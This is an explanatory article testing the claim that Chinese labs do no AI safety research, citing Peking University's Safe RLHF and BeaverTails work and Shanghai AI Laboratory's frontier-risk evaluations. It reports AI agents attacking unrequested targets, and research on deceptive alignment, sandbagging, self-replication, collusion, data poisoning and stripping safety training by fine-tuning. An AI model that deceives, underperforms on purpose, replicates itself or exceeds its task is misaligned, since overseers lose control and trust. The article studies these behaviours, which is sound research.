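# The claim that Chinese AI labs do no alignment or safety research

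## What the claim says, who makes it and why

People often claim, mostly in American debates about AI policy, that Chinese AI labs do no alignment or safety research. Alignment research is work on making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. Safety research includes alignment research, as well as work on studying and measuring serious harm from AI, whether from misuse or from loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The claim matters mainly because people use it to argue that American rules that slow American developers are self-defeating if Chinese developers ignore these dangers.

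Nathan Labenz and Samm Sacks both report versions of the claim in order to reject it, and neither names anyone who holds it. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about a two-week trip in July 2026, Labenz sets out to rebut a claim that Labenz still hears in American debates, though less than before: China does not care about AI safety and will never slow down. (Anthropic, an American AI company, sponsors the podcast; Labenz paid for the trip.) Sacks (2026), in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, a Financial Times column that the newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic on 17 November, describes Western commentators making a similar claim, that American safety researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the Communist Party.

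Named people tend to make a weaker claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), predicted that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Bauschard (2026) reproduces the passage in *The Race to What?*. Amodei is predicting that these projects will be careless, which they could be while still doing a good deal of research. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column of 1 December, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) makes the still milder point that Chinese industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow.

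The claim that a lab does no safety research is different from the claims that it does less, publishes less or will not slow down. A company might test its models thoroughly, leave the results unpublished and still develop new models as fast as its competitors.

### Which labs, and what work

"Lab" covers three kinds of organisation. Company developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), build and release leading models. State-backed labs are research institutes with government support, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* lists among the Chinese bodies that evaluate AI systems for risk. University groups include PKU-Alignment at Peking University, which developed a training method called Safe RLHF. Americans who say "AI lab" usually mean a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, so the claim most naturally concerns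 company developers, but people easily extend it to the whole country when they argue.

The work also divides into alignment research, tests for frontier risks, and safeguards. Frontier risks are the severe risks from the most capable models, such as loss of control and help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Safeguards are measures in or around a released model that make it refuse or block harmful requests. Evidence about one kind of work is weak evidence about another. An outsider can't tell from a university paper on alignment whether Moonshot checks its models for help with pathogens, and a company can build decent safeguards from other people's published methods without doing any alignment research of its own.

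A company can do safety work without publishing it. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Channing Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly runs internal tests for frontier risks and does not release the results. Outsiders can't distinguish such a company from one that runs no tests.

### One word for safety and security

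The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Lee points out that this blurs the line between frontier risk, public safety and regime security, which American policy language separates more sharply. In September 2026, for example, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay naming six kinds of AI risk. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that these included a threat to the country's political regime. Chen put political security first, describing hostile forces using synthetic audio and video to stir up unrest. The essay could reasonably be read as evidence that Chinese officials fear AI or that they fear dissent.

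The same doubt applies to statements by China's leaders. In July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly mentioned AI and "loss of control" (失控), the first time he is known to have raised that risk for AI in particular. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* concluded that the phrase probably did refer to AI systems going wrong, but found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it. It also warned that official safety language can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. China Media Project (2025) called the English terms "AI safety" and "AI security" fuzzy around the world too, but insisted that Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally from Western ones.

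Counting Chinese documents that mention *anquan* therefore settles very little without checking which harm each rule, test or paper addresses. Sacks gives two contrasting examples. Rules from 2023 require public generative AI products to uphold core socialist values, and officials review those products mainly for compliance with censorship. But a September 2026 report on frontier risks, linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator), covers attacks on power, transport and health systems as well as catastrophic loss of control, and recommends evaluation before deployment.

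### Four readings

With these distinctions in hand, the claim can mean at least four things.

- (A) Nobody in China does alignment or safety research. A single serious counterexample from any of the three kinds of lab refutes this.
- (B) The company developers do none. Work at universities and state-backed labs is beside the point here, unless company staff take part in it.
- (C) The companies do some but publish little. This is a matter of degree, and testing it means counting what firms release with their models and comparing the result with American practice.
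- (D) What they call safety is mainly political content control. This is about proportions, so neither one censorship rule nor one biosecurity test decides it.

Reading A is hard to defend, because Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, counts 50 to 60 Chinese papers on frontier safety a month. The other readings have more serious backers. Sacks's unnamed commentators hold something like D. Lee is close to C, calling the companies' safety work real but public discussion of it limited. Lee also leans somewhat towards D, saying that a Chinese developer's most pressing worry is usually a regulatory violation over politically sensitive content, which could endanger the business. The named person who comes closest to B is Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, whom Derek Thompson interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026). Chorzempa thinks that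 Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans, and expect to use the results. Even this falls short of B, since a firm that borrows most of its methods may still do some work itself.

### The "but China" argument

Labenz calls the reply to any proposed American rule the "but China" endpoint. Thompson often hears a short version of it: America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot. Safety research comes up only in a longer version, which runs roughly as follows.

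1. Restraint, whether a pause or a legal duty, slows American labs.
2. Chinese labs will not slow down in response.
3. Chinese labs do not care about safety.
4. Therefore restraint hands the lead to less careful developers, and the world ends up in more danger than it would have been without the restraint.

Whether the first premise holds depends heavily on the rule. A duty to publish test results presumably delays a developer far less than a pause would, and a country with a comfortable lead can lose some of it and still be ahead.

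The claim about research bears directly on only the third premise. If the strong form of the claim is false, the argument is weaker but does not fail, because it only requires Chinese labs to be less careful, not to do no safety research at all. The claim also gives the second premise some indirect support, since a developer that sees no danger has no safety reason to slow down. However, a developer that sees the danger and studies it may still keep going.

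Amodei writes that Anthropic, an American lab, has devoted a substantial part of its effort to AI risks since its founding. Over the same period it built ever more capable models, and only in 2026 did Amodei conclude that investing in risk prevention was not enough and that the pace of development had to slow. There are similar cases in China. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to overtake Liu's specialty within a year. Liu keeps working, reasoning that other companies' models would advance just the same if DeepSeek's people slacked off. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could come to threaten human survival, but jacquesthibs (2026) observes in *Trump on superintelligence* that it did not call for slowing down.

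Evidence of Chinese safety research would not by itself show that China will slow down. That depends on what the Chinese government does, and its record is mixed. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Chinese companies could not launch their chatbots for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards. This counts against the claim that China would never slow down, but it was a domestic decision about services for the Chinese public. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia, in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), called China "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American firms. When Xi and Donald Trump met in Washington that September, neither side agreed to slow anything.

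### Amodei's essay and the Chinese replies

Amodei's essay is unusual because it uses a version of the China argument while asking for restraint. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody asked them to attack. The plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. China limits the second step because, as Bauschard summarises it, Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. To protect that lead, Amodei asks Washington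 to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

Amodei's argument depends only partly on the sentence about alignment risks. Amodei adds that the Chinese projects would be dangerous even if they avoided those risks, because they could then dominate democracies militarily, and alignment research in China would not address that worry. Bauschard calls the whole case that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". The contrast with careful American companies also seems inconsistent with the rest of the essay, where Amodei's main example is an American failure and Amodei acknowledges that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

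The replies came within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for curbing Chinese AI (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*). The commerce ministry saw it as proof that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony". *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) collects further responses, including an objection from the technology commentator Xiang Ligang that Amodei wants to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time.

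Chinese engineers were angrier than the officials. In the same blog post, Liu likened Anthropic permanently controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent but found the online response overwhelmingly supportive.

This dispute was about motives and chips, so it is weak evidence that Beijing is indifferent to risk. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, interprets the Chinese position as a demand for an equal say when countries set AI standards.

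### What each side gains

The claim helps opponents of American regulation. Sacks says the line about China protecting only the Party serves as a pretext for blocking new guardrails in the United States. Many of these opponents argue only that the United States must move fast. Trump answered calls for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI, wins", and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took Trump's side. Adding the claim that Chinese labs do no safety research lets them defend speed as safer, not just more profitable.

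Advocates of export controls can make their case without this claim. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, argued that chips are the most important controllable factor in whether the Chinese Communist Party closes the gap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, warned that their behaviour and security can differ from what ordinary evaluations detect. The warning is about products and doesn't establish how much research went into them. Still, if Chinese labs are seen as careless, denying them chips looks like a benefit to everyone, when it might otherwise look like a bid for American primacy.

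American labs have money at stake as well as principle. In a policy paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and warns that Chinese labs are not far behind in model intelligence. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them, and they are often cheaper. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in the Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese labs. American labs benefit if their Chinese competitors are seen as reckless. This doesn't mean Amodei is insincere, and Zhang thinks Chinese analysts are wrong to look for a financial motive and overlook his conviction.

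Safety advocates who fear a race are split over the claim. In an interview for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei told Schneider that if the two countries were evenly matched, nothing would stop either from pushing ahead. A clear lead gives the leader time to be cautious, and the claim about Chinese labs is a reason to want that leader to be American. But the claim also weakens any hope of an agreement, because an agreement requires a partner that takes the danger seriously. That may be why people who want American rules, including Labenz, work so hard to refute it.

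### How people get it wrong honestly

Many who repeat the claim have nothing to gain from it and have not come across the evidence. Thompson describes very clever people in the AI industry who begin "I'm not a China expert, but…" and then defend a national strategy that depends on understanding China.

Language is a large part of why people make the claim. In July 2026 Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, where speakers cited safety centres in Berkeley and London as their models. The Cognitive Revolution could find no English-language coverage of the event, only the university's announcement in Chinese. People in China follow the American safety debate much more systematically, and Labenz learned of a large Chinese technology company that has an AI agent report on it daily. Chinese companies do little to correct the imbalance when they don't publish their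 own tests.

Westerners may also look in the wrong places. Much of the American field grew out of small nonprofits with wealthy patrons. China has no such sector, and the people doing comparable work there are mostly university professors with ordinary academic careers. They do not necessarily talk about AI risk the way their American counterparts do. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that warnings of AI doomsday strike many in China as remote and distinctly Western. Labenz asked a professor who has published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compare their "p(doom)", their personal estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, over lunch. The professor said they did not and asked whether Americans really do.

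## Alignment research at Peking University: Safe RLHF and BeaverTails

The clearest counterexample to reading A, that nobody in China does alignment or safety research, is the work of PKU-Alignment, a Peking University group that works to make language models safer and less toxic. In 2023 its members published a dataset, BeaverTails, and a training method, Safe RLHF. These show that reading A was already false then, but they can't show what Chinese researchers are doing now, because both are old for the field and used models that are tiny by today's standards.

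### One score for two aims

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to be a useful assistant. A standard method for this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and people say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers then run the language model on many prompts and adjust it towards answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

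People can prefer an answer for conflicting reasons. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer gives full, well-organised instructions, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The instructions are more helpful and the refusal is less harmful. A rater who can give only one verdict has to weigh the two privately. Different raters will weigh them differently, and the reward model will learn an unplanned mix of their judgments. The Peking University group instead asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

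### The BeaverTails data

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took the provocative questions in its dataset mainly from data that Anthropic had published for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to expose its faults. Alpaca-7B, a small model from Stanford University, wrote several answers to each question. More than 70 crowdworkers, all with a college-level education and good English, then labelled the results.

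Raters first checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm: hate speech; discrimination; violence; financial and property crime; privacy violation; drugs and weapons; non-violent unethical behaviour; sexual content; controversial topics and politics; misinformation about ethics, law and safety; terrorism and organised crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. A pair counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Because raters judged the whole pair, one with an alarming question could still count as safe if the answer neutralised the risk. Only one category mentions politics, so BeaverTails is evidence against the idea that Chinese safety work is mainly political censorship.

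Next, the crowdworkers ranked several answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and near the bottom for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer had to go above every unsafe one.

The larger of the two released versions of BeaverTails has 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, an average of 3.34 per pair. The pairs come from 16,851 prompts, and raters marked 55% of the pairs unsafe. This version also has 361,903 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness. Raters agreed with one another 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 62% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 61% on which was less harmful. Random choices would agree half the time, so the rankings are fairly noisy.

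### How Safe RLHF works

Safe RLHF trains two scoring models on data of this kind. The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, as in ordinary RLHF. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and assigns a higher cost to the more harmful of two answers.

Dai and colleagues also trained the cost model on the safe and unsafe labels, because rankings only show which answer is worse, not where "unsafe" begins. They treated each label as a comparison with an imagined borderline answer whose cost is zero, so an unsafe answer should get a positive cost and a safe answer a negative one.

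With R for reward and C for cost, the training problem is:

maximise the average of R, subject to: the average of C ≤ −d

The averages are taken over the training prompts and the model's answers to them, and the developer sets d to make the limit tighter or looser. Ideally the limit would apply to every answer, but Dai and colleagues judged that hard to achieve with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead. This is a weaker constraint, because many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones. Other researchers have since worked on this weakness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of their methods: HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs.

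To solve the problem, the method combines both aims into one score, R − λC, where λ (lambda) is a Lagrange multiplier that sets how heavily harm counts against an answer. In a made-up example, answer A is helpful but unsafe, with a reward of 2 and a cost of +1. Answer B is less helpful but safe, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. A scores 2 − λ and B scores 1 + λ.

| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
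|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | B |

B scores higher than A once λ exceeds 0.5. The researchers don't have to find the right λ in advance, because training alternates between adjusting the language model and adjusting λ. If λ starts at zero, the model moves towards answers like A and the average cost goes over the limit. The procedure then raises λ until answers like B score higher. When the average cost is back under the limit, the procedure lowers λ again to keep the model from becoming overcautious. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, gives the update rule as ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × J, where J is the average cost minus the limit and α sets the size of the step.

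### The experiment on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues tried the method on their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, which is Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model further trained on 52,000 instruction examples. In each of three rounds, the current model generated three to six answers per prompt, crowdworkers labelled them, and the group trained new reward and cost models, then adjusted the language model. From the second round onwards, researchers also tried by hand to get harmful answers from the model and added the prompts that succeeded to the prompt set.

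On the group's evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. A model can reach a low figure by refusing everything, so the helpfulness ratings matter just as much. The group used Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players by who beats whom. By human judgment, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, raters would find its answer more helpful than the original model's about 89% of the time and less harmful about 80%. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

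The evidence for the design itself comes from comparisons with other methods. Ordinary RLHF, with a single verdict per comparison, made the model much more helpful but improved its harmlessness far less. Raters also agreed less often when they had to give one verdict (62%) than when they judged helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) separately. The group also tried fixing the weight on harm in advance, at seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one aim to the other, and even moderate weights did worse than letting λ adjust during training. Replacing the cost model with a plain safety classifier also gave much weaker results on harm. Only GPT-4 judged these comparisons between methods, so the results are less secure than the human ratings.

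The 2.45% figure covers only test prompts that the group assembled itself, partly from its own attacks, and only single exchanges. The failure rate in real use could differ, since a determined user can draw harmful answers from a model over a long conversation. The cost model from the final round also misclassified about one in seven test answers when sorting them into safe and unsafe. The paper is still alignment research by any ordinary standard, because it states a clear problem and a precise method, tests that method against alternatives, and came with public code and data so that others could check it.

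### Harmful text and loss of control

The 2023 papers mostly concern harmful text from a small chatbot, while a critic might say that the danger that matters is loss of control. None of the 14 categories covers a model that deceives its developers or resists correction, and a model that behaved well only during tests would have scored very well. But American companies were doing the same sort of work. Dai and colleagues point out that both OpenAI and Anthropic had used adversarial safety prompts in their own RLHF. Anyone who discounts Safe RLHF for not addressing loss of control also has to discount a good part of American alignment work from the same period.

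The group's later research also comes closer to the question of control. A little further training can strip a model of its safety training, and Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. A year later, the paper won a best paper award at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology.

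Their theory treats a language model as a data compressor. A model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits, so its compression rate on a dataset measures how well it fits that dataset. Under certain assumptions, they proved that when further training disturbs a model, the change in its fit to each earlier dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size. A model's initial training uses far more data than its alignment, so the disturbance damages alignment far more. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

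They tested this in two ways:

- **Resistance.** They saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and the reverse. Going backwards was easier, in the sense of a lower training error, in every comparison across three Llama models and three datasets, including BeaverTails. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327.
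- **Rebound.** They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training began safer but deteriorated faster. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more initial training data.

The theory assumes a particular distribution of the data, and the group could not afford to test it throughout training. If the finding holds for much larger models, anyone with a copy of a model trained with Safe RLHF could undo that training with little effort. Ji and colleagues warn that if methods for reversing alignment improve, the safeguards on open-weight models, which include many Chinese models, will become much easier to break.

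*Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, deals directly with loss of control, a problem that Chinese researchers supposedly ignore. The paper is about models that appear aligned while covertly pursuing other goals. The researchers trained a model to assess its own reasoning as it writes, and to flag and suppress deceptive strategies. On their own benchmark, which has five categories of deception, this cut deceptive behaviour by 43.8% on average without making the model less accurate. More than half of the behaviour remained, and a model that deceives others might presumably learn to give false reports about itself too.

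### A university group and the companies

The other objection is that PKU-Alignment is not a company, and so not a "lab" in the sense critics usually mean. This doesn't make reading A true, but the group's papers alone can't refute reading B, the narrower claim about company developers. For that, it matters whether companies took part in the work or used it.

At least one Chinese company worked with the group early on. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes a pair of models from the Beijing company Baichuan. Seven of the paper's authors were from Peking University, and six of those seven also wrote *Safe RLHF*, which has eight authors. Baichuan modelled its safety test on BeaverTails. The test had 70,000 prompts in seven categories, including "sensitive topics". However, Baichuan did not adopt the main idea of Safe RLHF, which was to separate helpfulness from harmlessness.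 Its safety training used a single reward model that combined the two.

The best-documented corporate user of the data is Microsoft, an American company. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) reports that Microsoft used BeaverTails and other open datasets in the safety training of its small Phi-3 models, after improving the datasets, in part by having GPT-4 rewrite answers. The whole safety programme cut harmful output by an average of 75% on prompts from the company's red team, but it is not known how much BeaverTails contributed. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) lists the dataset again. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) names four other open safety datasets instead, so Microsoft may have stopped using BeaverTails. Like Baichuan, Microsoft used the group's data but not its constrained training. It trained the Phi-3 models on example answers and with direct preference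 optimization, a simpler method that needs no separate reward model.

Academic researchers have taken up the method. Within five months, *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) had combined the cost limit with the simpler direct preference optimization. Researchers also still use the group's data. *GD²PO* (2026), which proposes a way to train on several conflicting rewards at once, tests its models on 8,211 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a successor to BeaverTails. *RealGuard* (2026) uses both datasets to compare safeguards, including Qwen3Guard, an Alibaba model that detects harmful requests and answers. This is weak evidence about Alibaba, since a test of its product doesn't show that its own staff used the data.

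The group's links with industry have continued into 2026. Yang Yaodong, who leads the team, is listed with Baidu, ZTE and the security company 360 among the contributors and members in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The list shows that they belong to the same safety programme, but not what any of the companies does to its own models.

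## Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk studies and the count of Chinese safety papers

The best evidence that groups outside Peking University do safety research in China comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests leading models for frontier risks, and Concordia AI, which has been counting Chinese safety papers since 2023. If Peking University's group were the only one in China doing this work, reading A would still be false, but people who repeat the claim would be roughly right. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also work together, so it matters how far outsiders can check what they publish.

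### The laboratory and its 45-degree rule

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed lab, exists mainly to support China's AI industry and contribute technical breakthroughs. Safety is not its stated focus, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American think tank IAPS, but the laboratory has built a widely used platform for evaluating models and a safety benchmark, SALAD-Bench. Zhou Bowen has led the laboratory since July 2024. He was chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and then ran AI research at the Chinese retailer JD.com, according to MERICS's *Profile*.

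The laboratory's safety work follows what it calls the AI-45° Law, the principle that safety should rise in step with capability. The name refers to a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability, where both increase equally. The two have no common unit, so the principle is an aspiration that researchers can't measure exactly. It also gives no reason to stop building more capable models as long as safety keeps up, which suits an institute that works on both.

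### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which AI Frontiers describes as a detailed process for monitoring and managing frontier risks. The laboratory applied it in an accompanying study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025).

The analysis starts with where someone might use a model, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities the threat requires. In a cyberattack scenario, a moderately skilled attacker might use a model on a criminal group's anonymous servers to work faster, and the attack would require a mix of coding, reasoning and security knowledge. The framework derives two kinds of threshold from scenarios like this. A red line is an outcome that nobody should tolerate, and a yellow line is an early warning, defined as a concrete threat scenario that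 could contribute to such an outcome.

The thresholds divide models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone routinely, provided they keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger protections and a controlled release. If a model reaches the red zone, its developer should suspend development, release or both until the risk falls. American companies' safety policies are structured similarly, but here a research institute is judging other organisations' models, and it can't order DeepSeek or Alibaba to suspend anything.

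### What the laboratory found in 2025

The laboratory tested 18 models and looked at seven areas of risk. Eight of the models were Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba. The other ten came from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini.

| Area | What the laboratory tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Hacking exercises, and attacks without human help | All green |
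| Biological and chemical risks | Troubleshooting biology protocols; hazardous knowledge and refusals | Most possibly yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most yellow |
| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others | All green |
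| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory did not assign collusion a zone because it regards collusion as a risk to a whole system, which can't be judged from a single model's abilities. For biological and chemical risks, it wrote that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models and that a firmer verdict would need more detailed study of the threats.

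In the hacking exercises, for example, the laboratory gave each model control of an isolated computer with standard hacking tools, unrestricted internet access and permission to install anything else. The model had to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The tasks came from CyBench, an existing set of 40 professional-level challenges. Exercises like these test particular skills separately, so failing them is only moderately good evidence that a model could not help with a real attack.

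To compare risk with capability, the laboratory also needed a capability score. It rescaled each model's result on every benchmark:

rescaled result = (model's result − lowest result) ÷ (highest result − lowest result)

The best model on a benchmark therefore gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The laboratory averaged these figures over general benchmarks, did the same for benchmarks specific to the risk, and gave the two averages equal weight. The score is relative to the other models in the study, so a different selection of models would change it.

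Newer models had gradually lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. Safety in these areas was falling while capability rose, which fits poorly with the 45-degree rule. The green result for uncontrolled AI research covers less than its name suggests, because the models were tested for hidden aims, not for the ability to carry out AI research. These models are now well over a year old, so the green zones can't be assumed to describe current ones.

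The study is strong evidence against the idea that Peking University is alone in this work. It is also some evidence against reading D, that Chinese safety work is mainly political content control, because none of the seven areas is about political content. Two of them, self-replication and strategic deception, are classic concerns of American researchers who worry about loss of control.

### The 2026 update

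Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the study in February under the same title, with 13 newer models. Eight were again Chinese, this time from six companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. No DeepSeek model was included. The Western models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The summary of results no longer sorts models into zones, so it is hard to tell whether any had crossed a line since 2025.

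In the update's hacking exercises, models solved easy and moderate tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from mistakes. The team also found that contaminating 1% to 5% of a model's training data was enough to make it dishonest in unrelated areas. It studied agents that pick up unsafe habits as they accumulate their own memories and tools, and found that safety reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection.

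Liu and colleagues also tried to reduce the risks they measured, which is alignment research as well as testing. A training method meant to make models less vulnerable to persuasion cut a measure of opinion shift by up to 62.36% without harming the models' general abilities. To reduce deception, they lowered the share of bad training data, but this improved honesty only marginally.

Other institutions now run similar tests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of frontier-risk tests from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the same month, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, was guarded about the change. CAICT's published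 results had narrowed during 2025, and the tests scheduled for early 2026 covered only part of the new list.

### What Concordia counts

Concordia published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report in October 2023 and the latest, as Wagner and Lindblad (2026) announced in *AI Safety in China*, on 14 July 2026. The Spring 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024), explains how the counting works. A paper qualifies if Chinese authors made a substantial contribution and it studies the safety of frontier models, meaning mainly large general-purpose models or models for scientific research. Concordia then sorts papers by topic:

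- alignment
- robustness, or resistance to attacks and other disturbances
- evaluations that look for dangerous abilities
- interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model
- systemic safety, which covers cyberattacks, scientific misuse, watermarks and the detection of deepfakes

Concordia leaves out military weapons and most of the security side of *anquan*, such as protecting data and model weights from theft. It also leaves out safety research on smaller models and acknowledges that this excludes many relevant papers.

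It is less clear whether Concordia counts work on content moderation. Its page on how it selects papers does not mention such work. Elsewhere in the report, Concordia treats content security as separate from frontier safety and criticises Chinese industry associations for concentrating on content security. But the papers it highlights include FLAMES, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory that tests for Chinese values such as harmony as well as ordinary harmlessness. The count probably includes some borderline papers. They would have to make up most of the total for reading D to hold, which is unlikely because the topics in the 2024 report range from chemical misuse to power-seeking.

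| Period | Frontier safety papers a month |
|---|---|
| Seven months to autumn 2023 | 6 on average |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 on average |
| June 2025 | about 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The first two figures come from the Spring 2024 report, and the last two from EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which summarises Concordia's July 2026 report. The earlier figures are averages over several months, while the later ones cover single months, so a conference deadline can easily push them up. Even so, output has roughly quadrupled in two years.

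Concordia counts only Chinese papers, so this growth doesn't measure China's share of the world's safety research. AI research of every kind has also grown quickly in the same period. All four figures could be right even if China does much less safety research than the United States, or devotes a tiny part of its total effort to safety, but not if the work comes from one unusual group in Beijing.

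### Who writes the papers and who pays

In 2024 Concordia identified 11 key research groups, each with at least one senior researcher who had guided three or more frontier safety papers. Most were at universities, including Peking, Tsinghua, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. By July 2026 there were 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to about one paper in ten, which would be five or six of those published in April.

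That leaves eight groups for companies, state-backed labs and everyone else. If Shanghai AI Laboratory is one of them, companies can account for seven at most, or a quarter of the total. Even that could overstate Chinese companies' share, as the 2024 list shows. One of its industry groups was Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American firm. Another was at ByteDance, whose researchers had done the relevant work in the United States, according to Concordia. But staff at Chinese companies also contribute to papers led by universities. For example, researchers from Tencent's WeChat joined a Peking University study of hidden triggers that make AI agents misbehave. The counts therefore give very little support to the absolute form of reading B, that company developers do no such work, but they do show that companies play a small part in the published research.

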